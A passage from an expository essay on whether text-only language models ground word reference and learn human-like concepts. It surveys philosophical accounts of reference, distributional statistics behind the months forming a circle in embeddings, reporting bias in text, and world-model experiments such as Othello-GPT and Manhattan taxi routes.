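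To separate sensory experience from reference, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine an implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does. Engineers collect lifetimes of recordings from millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds. The network would associate "lemon" with yellow, a sour taste and the effort of squeezing, so it would have all the sensorimotor grounding anyone could require. But like a language model, it would have learned only by predicting records of other people's contact with the world. If a language model can't refer to lemons because it has had no direct contact with them, neither can this network. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, though they accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does.

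Their positive account requires two things. First, an internal state must carry information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, evolution or learning must have selected the state because it carried that information. The second condition is needed because a representation, unlike smoke, can be mistaken. For example, some neurons in the visual system evolved to respond to edges because detecting edges helped animals survive. If one of them fires when there is no edge, that counts as an error because the neuron has failed to do what it was selected for.

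Text can meet the first requirement indirectly, since lemons affect people and people write about lemons. In a later post also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mostly on fine-tuning, a part of post-training, to meet the second. If this training rewards accurate answers, a state that carries information about lemons can persist because that information made the answers true. They suggest more tentatively that prediction alone may be enough in tightly constrained domains such as board games.

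Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on the post, objected that engineers also tune simple automatic controllers, such as those that regulate industrial equipment, so that their internal states guide successful behaviour. It seems odd to say that such a device refers to anything. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept some of this, because they explicitly don't claim that a model with grounded states understands language or has a mind. But reference in their sense may then be quite common and tell us little about how rich a concept is. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but thinks the problem is still unsolved.

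The post also raises a possibility that matters more for concept convergence, which is that models' internal states might refer to real features of the world that don't correspond to any human concept. This could happen because models have very different training histories from ours, and training rewards them for different things. For example, a state might track the combination of acidity and price that best predicts how reviewers describe a fruit. That state would be about fruit, even though nobody has a word for the combination.

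### A signal, or a loan

Yetman (2025), in *Text as a source of perceptual signal*, goes further and treats text as something a system could perceive through. Light, pressure waves and airborne chemicals carry information about their sources, which animals with the right receptors can use to perceive the world. Yetman argues that human writing also carries enough information to play this role, and that recent language models are sensitive to it in the right way. He concludes that symbols can be grounded from text alone, though not that the models are perceivers. This challenges Bender and Koller's premise that form alone can't reveal its connection to the world.

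The comparison is limited because writers choose what to mention, whereas a lemon reflects yellow light whether or not anyone finds its colour interesting. A model that reads about lemons therefore has the same problem as the reader of coin-toss reports. Perception has distortions too, but someone looking at an object can often correct them by moving closer or turning it over.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) also start from models' dependence on human writers but draw the opposite conclusion. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* argues that models get around the symbol grounding problem without solving it, because they use content that people have already grounded. In the paper's formal framework, a person can learn about the world through experience or by reading, while a model has no experience. Its output becomes statements about the world only when a person interprets it.

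The framework also defines success. For a given question, let P_human be everything a well-informed person could conclude from reliable human writing, and let P_AI be everything people would take the model's answers to assert. The model succeeds if

P_AI ⊆ P_human,

which means that it asserts nothing outside the human set. If reliable sources support "lemons are sour" and "lemons contain citric acid", a model that asserts only the first has succeeded. One that adds "lemons grow underground" has hallucinated. Floridi and colleagues accept that a hallucination in this sense could happen to be true, since the benchmark is what human sources support. The definition is a reasonable test of whether a model is a reliable guide to human knowledge. But it can't credit a model with a correct distinction that people have missed, so it measures inheritance and has no way to register convergence.

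Floridi and colleagues agree with the externalists that a model is connected to lemons through people. They disagree about whether this borrowed connection counts as the model's own. Ordinary speakers also borrow connections when they talk about electrons or Napoleon, but many of their other words don't depend on borrowing, whereas all of a text-only model's words do.

Rhee takes a position between them. He objects to picturing reference as a single line from a word to an object, because we never see such a line in anyone else's head. We decide that a person is talking about Paris because she can answer questions about it, tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and stay on the subject. Rhee calls the collection of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences and social uses behind a word its referential profile. A model lacks the memories and perceptions, but training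 can turn the traces that human practice leaves in language into stable numerical relations. Rhee concludes that models may have a derivative form of reference that depends on language. If he is right, reference and relational structure are more closely linked than the externalist examples suggest, since a model would need a good deal of structure before its words referred in this sense.

### The rotated colour wheel

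The web of relations around a word could also help a learner work out which thing in the world the word refers to, depending on how symmetrical the web is.

Imagine six hues spaced evenly around a wheel, in the order red, yellow, green, cyan, blue, magenta. The distance between two hues is the number of steps between them by the shorter route, so red is one step from yellow, two from green and three from cyan. A learner who has never seen colours knows the six names and all fifteen distances. She then sees the hues without labels and has to match the names to them.

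She can't do it. Suppose she moves every name one place around the wheel, so that she calls yellow "red", green "yellow" and so on. "Red" and "green" now name yellow and cyan, which are also two steps apart. Every other distance stays the same, so nothing she knows could reveal the mistake.

There are 720 ways to assign six names to six hues. The distances rule out all but 12, the six rotations of the wheel and their six mirror images, which reduces her uncertainty from about 9.5 bits to about 3.6. If someone points to red and names it, two assignments remain, because she could still have the wheel reversed, with yellow and magenta swapped and green and blue swapped. If someone also names yellow, only one remains. Here two labelled examples are enough to ground six words, much as Harnad's "horse" and "stripes" ground "zebra".

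The learner would need no labelled examples if the wheel were lopsided. Suppose green and cyan are only half a step apart. They are now the closest pair, so their names must go to the two closest hues, and the 12 assignments drop to two, one the mirror image of the other. Now suppose red and yellow are one and a half steps apart. The mirror image no longer fits, because it would give their names to magenta and blue, which are only one step apart. Only one assignment preserves all the distances, so the learner can find it by comparing distances alone.

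Real colours are lopsided in this way. The most vivid yellow is much lighter than the most vivid blue, for example, so swapping them would change how they relate to black and white. Text also connects colours to other things, such as yellow to lemons and red to blood. To rotate the colour words without contradicting the text, the learner would also have to reassign words like "lemon" and "blood", and each new change would have to fit everything else people write. Experiments can test how much of this structure text-only models pick up.

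In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) review evidence that systems trained separately on text, images, sound and brain recordings share much of their relational structure. They argue that a vector carries information only through its relations to other vectors. If engineers train the same network twice from different random starting points, the vector for "cat" will point in a different direction each time, but a simple transformation lines up the two sets of vectors. In one small experiment they describe, researchers matched ten categories between a vision model and a language model without any paired examples, and at best got all ten right.

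A unique match can still be hard to find. Ten categories allow 3,628,800 assignments, which a computer can check, but a whole vocabulary allows far more than any computer could. If the noise in the measurements is larger than the difference between a half step and a full step, a wrong assignment can also fit the data better than the right one. Even a perfect match might reflect people more than the world. Ramidi and Scharp reject the idea that the shared structure must reflect some fundamental level of reality, because all the data came from human activity on Earth.

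### When reference and structure come apart

In a more radical version of the rotated wheel, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers produced text with exactly the same statistics as English text, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and give the same answers as one trained on English.

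Such a language would be hard to construct. If "lemon" meant *hammer*, people wouldn't write about squeezing lemons into tea unless "squeezing" and "tea" had changed meaning too. Every word would have to change together so that the old sentences still described something people had reason to write down. The less symmetrical the relations between words are, the fewer such changes are possible. The English* argument that models can't work out what people are talking about is therefore weaker than it first appears.

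However, Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment shows that asymmetry can't completely settle what words refer to. Twin Earth is just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is made of XYZ instead of H₂O, and nobody on either planet knows any chemistry yet. People on both planets write the same sentences about "water", so the two communities have the same similarity structure, and a model trained on either planet's writing would be the same. "Water" has a unique place in the web of words, so no symmetry is involved. But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those are the liquids that each community has been drinking and naming.

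The speaker who can't tell elms from beeches is the opposite case, because his words refer to the right trees but he has almost no structure to separate them. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right about models, a very poor language model could refer to lemons as successfully as a very good one. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view, even the best model's words refer to nothing, although its hidden states might group fruit exactly as people do. Both accept that people can still learn true things from the model's output by treating it as meaningful.

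So a model might sort colours as people do even if its word "red" doesn't refer to red. Reference alone also wouldn't help the engineer worried about deception, because the model's word "deception" could refer to deception through a long chain of human speakers while the model's behaviour depended on an internal grouping different from the human one.

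## How facts about the world end up in the statistics of text

A text-only model can arrange fruits, colours or months as people do only if that arrangement affects which words people write. In the 1950s the linguists Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth argued that it does, an idea now called the distributional hypothesis. Carter, Keller and Hoffman define it in *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (2025) as the claim that two expressions are similar in meaning to the extent that they appear in similar contexts. "Lemon" and "lime" could be similar by this standard even if nobody ever wrote them in the same sentence, as long as both often appear near "squeeze", "zest" and "gin".

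Raw counts measure this badly, because a word like "the" appears near everything. Researchers therefore compare each count with what chance would produce. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) of two words i and j is

PMI(i, j) = ln [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ].

P(i) and P(j) are the two words' shares of the text, and P(i, j) is the probability of drawing i and j if you pick a word at random and then one of its neighbours. Suppose "December" makes up one word in 1,000 and "ski" one in 10,000. If the two were unrelated, you would draw the pair once in 10 million tries, which gives a ratio of 1 and a PMI of zero. If you actually draw it four times in 10 million, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is ln 4, or about 1.39. If "August" is as common as "December" but appears with "ski" only once in 20 million tries, the ratio is 0.5 and the PMI is about −0.69.

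The average PMI over all pairs, weighted by how often each pair occurs, is the mutual information. It measures how much one word tells you about its neighbour. (The mediation error for natural latents is a quantity of this kind.)

The numbers would come out this way even if nobody wrote "people ski in winter", as long as people who mention skiing tend to mention the date.

### From counts to a circle

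Several teams have found that language models' hidden states arrange the months in a circle. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) derive that circle from counts of word pairs.

They start with static word embeddings, which learn from nothing else. Training one of these models roughly amounts to choosing vectors whose dot products (multiply matching coordinates, then add) reproduce a table called M*. If r is the ratio inside the logarithm above, each entry in the table is

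M* = 2(r − 1) / (r + 1).

The entry for December and ski is 1.2, and the entry for August and ski is −0.67. The entries are close to the PMI when r is near 1, but they always fall in the range from −2 to 2. The PMI of two words that never co-occur is minus infinity, which no set of vectors could match.

The main assumption is that the months are symmetric, meaning that r for any two months depends only on the time between them. January and March then have the same r as June and August. Each row in the table of r values is the row above it shifted by one place, which makes the table a circulant matrix. Karkada and colleagues found that the symmetry approximately holds in English Wikipedia, where r falls roughly exponentially as the gap between months grows.

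Four seasons are enough to show what follows. Suppose each season has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with its neighbours and 0.2 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Winter | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Spring | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Summer | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Autumn | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

An eigenvector of a table is a pattern of numbers that keeps its shape when you multiply it by the table, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it grows or shrinks. The pattern (1, 0, −1, 0) is positive in winter and negative in summer. Multiplying it by the winter row gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, by the spring row 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, by the summer row 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, and by the autumn row 0. The result is 0.8 times the original pattern, so the eigenvalue is 0.8. Every season has the same row, only shifted, so the shifted pattern (0, 1, 0,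 −1) also has eigenvalue 0.8. The constant pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5 = 2.2, and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Scaling each pattern to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue turns these patterns into coordinates. The constant pattern gives every season the same coordinate, so subtracting the average vector, a step called centring, removes it. The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.8 are then the strongest, and they put winter at (0.63, 0), spring at (0, 0.63), summer at (−0.63, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.63). The seasons therefore lie on a circle in the right order. The shape is a circle rather than an oval because the symmetry makes the two eigenvalues equal. The alternating pattern adds a small third coordinate, 0.22 for winter and summer and −0.22 for spring and autumn, which bends the circle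 into a shallow saddle.

Twelve months work the same way with more waves. Number the months t = 0 to 11, and let C(d) be the entry for two months that are d months apart. The main proposition, applied to months, is that if the symmetry holds and the vectors have enough dimensions, the centred vector for month t is

w(t) = √(2/12) · [ √λ₁ cos(2πt/12), √λ₁ sin(2πt/12), √λ₂ cos(4πt/12), √λ₂ sin(4πt/12), … ],

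where λₙ is the sum of C(d) · cos(2πnd/12) over d = 0 to 11. (The fastest wave, which just alternates from month to month, has no sine partner and gets a factor of √(1/12).) The proof relies on a standard fact, that sine and cosine waves are eigenvectors of every symmetric circulant matrix, whatever its entries. The months' table is symmetric because January's entry with March is the same as March's with January. λₙ measures how strongly the similarities follow a wave with n peaks a year. Because similarity declines steadily with time, the slowest wave has the largest λ, and its two coordinates trace out a circle.

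Karkada and colleagues computed M* for the 25,000 most common words in English Wikipedia, a corpus of 2.72 billion words, and found the predicted circle of months. "May" was out of place because it is also a verb. They found the circle again in the hidden states of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. There, a prompt making clear that "May" was a month mostly corrected its position. The proofs cover only static embeddings, so the match with Gemma is an observation. The simple version of the theory assumes that no eigenvalue is negative, which isn't true of Wikipedia. Its predictions get the relative sizes of the waves right but usually miss their overall scale. Similar mathematics gives an open curve for historical years and slow waves across a map for places, which helps explain why linear probes can recover dates and latitudes.

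### Erasing the months' own counts

The months still form a circle in the correct order without data on how often they appear together, although phrases like "from March to April" might seem to explain it. Karkada and colleagues showed this by setting the entry for every pair of months to zero, the value for words that co-occur exactly as often as chance predicts, and computing new 1,000-dimensional vectors from the altered table. The dot products of the new month vectors closely matched the erased entries.

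The paper's abstract describes this as removing all sentences in which two months co-occur, but the experiment changed only the table, not the text. So a sentence such as "the ski season runs from December to March" still counted towards the link between "ski" and both months. Deleting the sentences would have been a harsher test.

The circle survives because the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" goes with December more than August, while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. December and January therefore have similar rows in the table even when the entry for the two of them together is blank. In the paper's model of this, each seasonal word i has a peak time tᵢ, and at time t it occurs with probability

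P(i | t) = P(i) · [1 + g(t − tᵢ)],

where g is a bump that is highest at zero. If the words are otherwise independent once you know the time of year, then averaging over the year gives a ratio r that depends only on the gap between two words' peaks. The symmetry then follows from the seasons and no longer has to be assumed. The largest eigenvalues also grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, while the erased block stays at 12 by 12. If thousands of words carry the pattern, losing 144 entries hardly moves it.

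The researchers also reduced the table to the months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the month pairs erased, and recovered the order of the months. They could not recover it when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen".

Time of year behaves much like a natural latent here. Different groups of seasonal words each reveal it, and in the model it accounts for everything those groups have in common. A learner can also work out the order of the months from indirect clues, without copying any statement of it. But a table of how often pairs of words occur together is enough to do this, so finding the months arranged in a circle in a large language model isn't evidence of anything deeper.

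### What writers leave out

The vectors for historical years show how writers can distort such a pattern. Years are evenly spaced in time, but the curve formed by their vectors has kinks at the two world wars because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years.

Gordon and Van Durme, in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, used the term "reporting bias" in 2013 for this kind of gap between the world and its description in text. They compared real frequencies with counts from about a trillion words of web text. "Murdered" appeared almost four times as often as "breathed", and "was late" about fifteen times as often as "was on time". They also had accident statistics for the United States in 2006, which allow a rough comparison of how much people write about each kind of crash:

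| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Aeroplane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The web text also covers other years and countries, so the last column isn't a true rate, but that could hardly explain a difference of several thousandfold. Gordon and Van Durme give two reasons for the bias. People leave out what they expect their readers to know already, a habit that the philosopher Paul Grice described as a rule of conversation, and they prefer to write about what interests them. A machine that doesn't correct for this bias can reach badly wrong conclusions. Cyc, a large database of common-sense knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because everyone in its records from that time was famous.

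Writers also convey obvious facts indirectly. "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. The reader of coin-toss reports needed another kind of text to separate the coin's bias from the reporters' habits. Sentences like these are another kind of text, and a learner that can interpret them has some chance of correcting for what writers leave out.

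Object colours are a good test of how well text reflects the world, because people seldom mention a colour that everyone expects. In Google's collection of digitised books, "green banana" is more than four times as common as "yellow banana". *The World of an Octopus* (Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, 2021) compared people's judgements of how often 521 common objects come in each of eleven colours with the predictions of text-only models such as GPT-2. The predictions had an average correlation of about 0.63 with counts of phrases like "green banana", but only 0.40 to 0.43 with people's judgements. Paik and colleagues concluded that reporting bias inherently limits text-only training.

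That conclusion didn't hold up well for larger models. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) used the same data to test models with up to 540 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), compared with at most 1.5 billion in the earlier models. For the 198 objects with one typical colour, choosing the most frequent phrase gives the right colour 43.9% of the time. With five worked examples in the prompt, the largest version of GPT-3 scored 82.3% and Google's PaLM 80.8%. Without examples, they scored 71.2% and 53.0%. As the models grew, their answers matched people's more closely, while their agreement with the phrase counts levelled off or fell.

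Liu and colleagues point out that the counts only cover colours written directly before an object. A large model may have learned from longer passages that state the usual colour outright. In that case the text already contained the right answer, and models became better at finding it among more frequent but misleading phrases. Nobody can correct for a fact that leaves no trace in text, and some properties leave fainter traces than others. Carter and colleagues found that word vectors predicted people's ratings of shape very well but their ratings of brightness only modestly.

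### How much data reaches a child's eyes

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the main trouble with text is that there is too little of it. In 2024, when he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared a large training corpus with what a four-year-old has seen, as the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* records:

text: 10¹³ tokens × 2 bytes = 2 × 10¹³ bytes

vision: 16,000 waking hours × 3,600 seconds × 20 million bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

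In *Model Distillation*, Le (2025) breaks down the 20 million bytes per second as two eyes, a million nerve fibres per eye and ten bytes per second per fibre. The child receives more than fifty times as much data as the training text contains, even though a person would need about 170,000 years to read all that text. LeCun concluded that predicting words almost certainly can't produce a good world model, an internal representation of the state of the world that a system can use to predict what happens next.

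In 2026 he gave different figures, putting both the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input at about 10¹⁴ bytes, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*. The lower estimate for vision fits the biology better. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) cites an estimate of about 10⁷ bits per second for one human retina, scaled up from recordings in guinea pigs. At that rate, two eyes deliver about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ bytes over 16,000 hours.

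The usual reply is that most of these bytes are redundant. A child who stares at a wall for a minute takes in over a billion bytes by LeCun's 2024 figure and learns very little. The visual system itself discards nearly everything. *The restless brain*, a 2015 review, puts the flow of information at about 10¹⁰ bits per second arriving at the retina but only 10⁴ reaching the input layer of the visual cortex. The comparison with text therefore depends on where you count:

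| Where you count | Bits per second | Bytes in 16,000 hours | Compared with 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light arriving at the retina | 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 3,600 times as much |
| Optic nerves, LeCun's 2024 figure | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 58 times as much |
| Optic nerves, scaled from guinea pigs | 2 × 10⁷ | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 7 times as much |
| Input layer of the visual cortex | 10⁴ | 7 × 10¹⁰ | about 1/280 as much |

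LeCun accepts that video is redundant but sees this as an advantage. According to Le's notes on his argument, a system that learns by predicting missing parts of its data needs redundancy. If each moment were unrelated to the one before, there would be nothing to predict. A child can learn that objects keep their shape because a lemon looks almost the same from one second to the next. Text is redundant too, and the table counts raw bytes for both.

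Lex Fridman, the podcast's host, objected that language is highly compressed and may hold enough to build a model of the physical world. LeCun answered that people use mental models with little connection to language when they build or grasp something. He is probably right about grasping, but the byte count doesn't show it. A learner can find out from one sentence that lemons contain citric acid, which years of looking at lemons would never reveal. But the learner might not be able to work out how hard to twist a tight lid from any number of recipes. For shared concepts, the quantity of data matters less than which facts a learner could recover from it.

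### Text comes already sorted

Xie and Alanwar report that speech carries about 39 bits per second in all 17 languages that researchers have compared. A single eye has about six million cones, each producing roughly 270 bits per second, according to figures in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*. Together, the cones produce about 40 million times as many bits per second as speech carries. People describing what they see therefore have to leave out nearly all of it, and what they keep depends heavily on the distinctions their language has words for.

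Xie and Alanwar compare a language to a codebook that a community maintains. A word is an index into the codebook, and its content is in the heads of the people who use it. Text contains the indices and the relations between them. On this view, a text-only model can learn which entries are similar and how they combine, but it has to infer each entry's content from its neighbours.

The codebook also gives a text-only model many of its categories. A network that learns from unlabelled photographs has to discover that yellow shapes in bowls, on trees and cut into slices have something in common, whereas a text-only model gets the word "lemon" each time because writers have already decided which things are lemons. Even a simple table of word counts has a row for "lemon" before any learning begins. This makes it much easier for a model to end up with categories like ours, so the resemblance is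 weaker evidence that an independent learner would have reached them.

Human vocabularies aren't arbitrary. Xie and Alanwar cite work showing that the colour words of more than a hundred languages come close to the best possible trade-off between having few words and conveying precise information, so a learner that copies them may be copying something that others would also find. But that optimum is calculated for human eyes and purposes. Vocabularies also vary a great deal in what they cover. In most languages smells are the hardest sensations to name, yet speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in Malaysia, name smells as consistently as colours. A model trained only on English would learn a much poorer set of distinctions for smell than one trained on the same amount of Jahai text, if that much existed. Even within a language, people can use the same word for different concepts.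 One study that Xie and Alanwar cite found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings for common nouns such as "penguin" among 100 people, who each assumed that everyone else shared their own.

The circle of months combines both kinds of structure. The yearly cycle exists whether or not anyone writes about it, and a learner can recover it from scattered mentions of snow and beaches. English text links December with skiing because most people who write in English live in the Northern Hemisphere. In New Zealand, the ski season is in the middle of the year. The twelve points on the circle come from the calendar. A network trained on unlabelled outdoor photographs might well learn the seasons, because leaves and snow come and go with them, but nothing in the photographs would lead it to divide the year into twelve.

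## Whether predicting sequences builds a model of what produced them: small artificial worlds

A table of word counts can link December with skiing without containing anything about why it snows. Researchers disagree about whether a network that predicts text also builds an internal model of whatever produced the words.

In a March 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, whether a system that learns to predict human text could ever do better than humans. Sutskever replied, according to an automatic transcript on Metacast, that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it. For example, a chemist writes "the solution turned blue" because of what happened in the flask. A model that could always predict such reports would need something inside it that behaved like the flask.

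LeCun, who compared text with a child's eyesight, supports learning by prediction but objects to text as the training data. In *Learning Abstractions* (2026), he says he advocated self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its own data, for many years before it succeeded in language. Browning and LeCun, in *AI and the limits of language*, argue that words carry only a small part of human knowledge, so a system trained on them is "doomed to a shallow understanding". On this view, good predictions can come from what Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, call "surface statistics", a long list of correlations that doesn't reflect the process that produced the data.

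Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that, for a world with finitely many states and fixed rules, a model has recovered the rules completely if it is exactly right about which tokens can come next after every possible sequence. But being nearly right guarantees very little. In a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, where play continues until the board is full, a program that ignores the game and picks a column at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

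So Sutskever is right about perfect prediction, at least in worlds like these, and LeCun's worry applies to everything short of it.

### Four grades of world model

"World model" can refer to several different achievements. Suppose a walker starts on the first of five squares in a row and can't step off either end. The data are strings of steps, L for left and R for right, and a network learns to predict which steps are possible next. Its model of the walker's position could meet any of four standards:

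1. **The state can be decoded.** A probe can read the walker's square from the hidden states.
2. **Changing the state changes behaviour.** If you edit the hidden states so that the probe reads "square 5" and not "square 4", the network stops predicting R.
3. **The state is coherent.** R and RRL both end on square 2, so the network allows the same futures after either. It also separates square 2 from square 3. Both allow L or R next, but only square 3 allows LL.
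4. **The state carries over to new tasks.** After a few examples of a new question that depends on the square, such as whether its number is odd, the network answers correctly for other strings.

A probe can decode a representation that plays no part in the model's response. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call such a representation "inert" in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*.

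### A board that nobody described

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one enemy disc in a straight line between two of the player's own, and trapped discs change colour. Li and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "E3". Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square that players can move to. They gave it no information about the rules, the colours of the discs or which squares were neighbours.

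After the model was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorising games doesn't alone explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a model trained without the games that began with one particular opening move of the four possible, which make up a quarter of all possible games.

They then tried to decode whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, only slightly better than probes on a network with random weights. A probe with one extra layer, which let it combine numbers in more complicated ways, was wrong only 1.7% of the time, compared with about 25% for the same kind of probe on the random network.

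To test whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its hidden states until the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The two lists differed by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked just as well on boards that no legal game can reach, so the model couldn't have learned those positions from its training data. Othello-GPT therefore meets the first two standards.

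The earlier linear probes had failed because they were trained to detect the wrong concept. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to classify each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move, with up to 99.6% accuracy. The rules are the same for both players, so a network that predicts legal moves needs to distinguish the current player's discs from the opponent's, and colour matters only for working out which are which.

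Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. Then

colour = m × t,

with +1 for black and −1 for white. A linear probe can add weighted numbers but can't multiply two of them together, so it can't recover the colour from m and t. Nanda and colleagues could also change a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the hidden states at each layer, which worked as well as the earlier, more complicated method.

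People usually describe the discs as black and white. The model uses a different concept, but anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two, and concept convergence requires only that. Even so, a linear search for the human concept almost missed the model's. An engineer looking for "deception" could make the same mistake if the model's concepts drew different distinctions from ours.

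Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar features of the board. If the games come from a program making random moves, the transcripts contain no human opinions about which positions belong together. Agreement between these models is then better evidence of convergence than agreement between models trained on web text, although they still learned from the same kind of data.

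Late in the game, OthelloGPT probably uses two methods to find legal moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the one researchers usually describe, in which the model first updates its internal representation of the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Editing that representation changed the model's late-game predictions, which suggests that it still uses this method then. But Nanda and colleagues found that late in the game the model often works out the legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board, so it must also use another method, possibly shortcuts that work when few squares are empty.

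Adam Karvonen extended the approach to chess in 2024 with a model trained on transcripts of real games. He could decode and edit the model's internal representation of the board, and he found that the model also estimated the players' skill, since strong and weak players make different moves.

Even a perfect internal model of the board wouldn't determine which physical square a token refers to. Othello is symmetrical, like the evenly spaced colour wheel, so rotating the board 180 degrees or reflecting it across either diagonal changes neither the starting position nor the rules. Someone who knew every possible transcript but had never seen a labelled board would have four equally good ways to match the names to the squares.

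### A map of Manhattan with impossible streets

Vafa and colleagues tested for coherence with taxi rides in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gave a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One model learned from the shortest routes between real pick-up and drop-off points. Another learned from shortest routes calculated after randomly varying the street lengths to imitate traffic. A third learned from random walks through the streets.

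All three models chose a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time, and the first found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys. The coherence score in the table measures whether a model allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same destination. A perfect model would score 1. To create detours, the researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one.

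| Training routes | Intersection decoded by a probe | Coherence score | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% of turns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% |
| Shortest, with varied street lengths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% |

The researchers also reconstructed the street map that each model's routes implied. The map from the random-walk model included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. Occasional random errors don't explain these streets, because when the researchers added such errors to correct routes at the same rate, the resulting map looked much more like Manhattan. Yet the random-walk model coped best with detours, so an incoherent map doesn't always make a model fragile.

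The models that learned from shortest routes failed because their data never showed a driver recovering from a wrong turn. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello. The Othello-GPT trained on random games passed their coherence tests and handled detours, while one trained on championship games did neither. Experts avoid most bad positions, so their games reveal less about the rules.

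This is a kind of reporting bias. Most human writing has a purpose, and in that respect it resembles championship games more than random ones. But people also write about getting lost and correcting mistakes, which a collection of perfect routes leaves out.

Vafa and colleagues also tested general language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement, but it scored only 0.21 for treating two sets of clues as equivalent when they left the same arrangements open. This result is evidence that a model can be accurate without being coherent. It is weaker evidence of what current models can do, because GPT-4 is now several generations old.

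### Kepler without Newton

In the early 1600s Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn the law of gravity behind them.

They trained a model on 10 million simulated solar systems, and it predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law says that

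F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. Five samples gave five different formulas. When the researchers ran the same search on a system that had access to the true masses and positions, it found Newton's law each time.

The same paper reports another failure to carry a model over to a new task, this time in Othello. The researchers gave each board a random label of 0 or 1, showed a trained network 100 examples, and checked how it labelled other positions. If the network relied on the board, it would give the same label to any two sequences of moves that led to the same board. A trained transformer, the type of network behind most language models, did no better at this than an untrained one, scoring 0.70 against 0.71.

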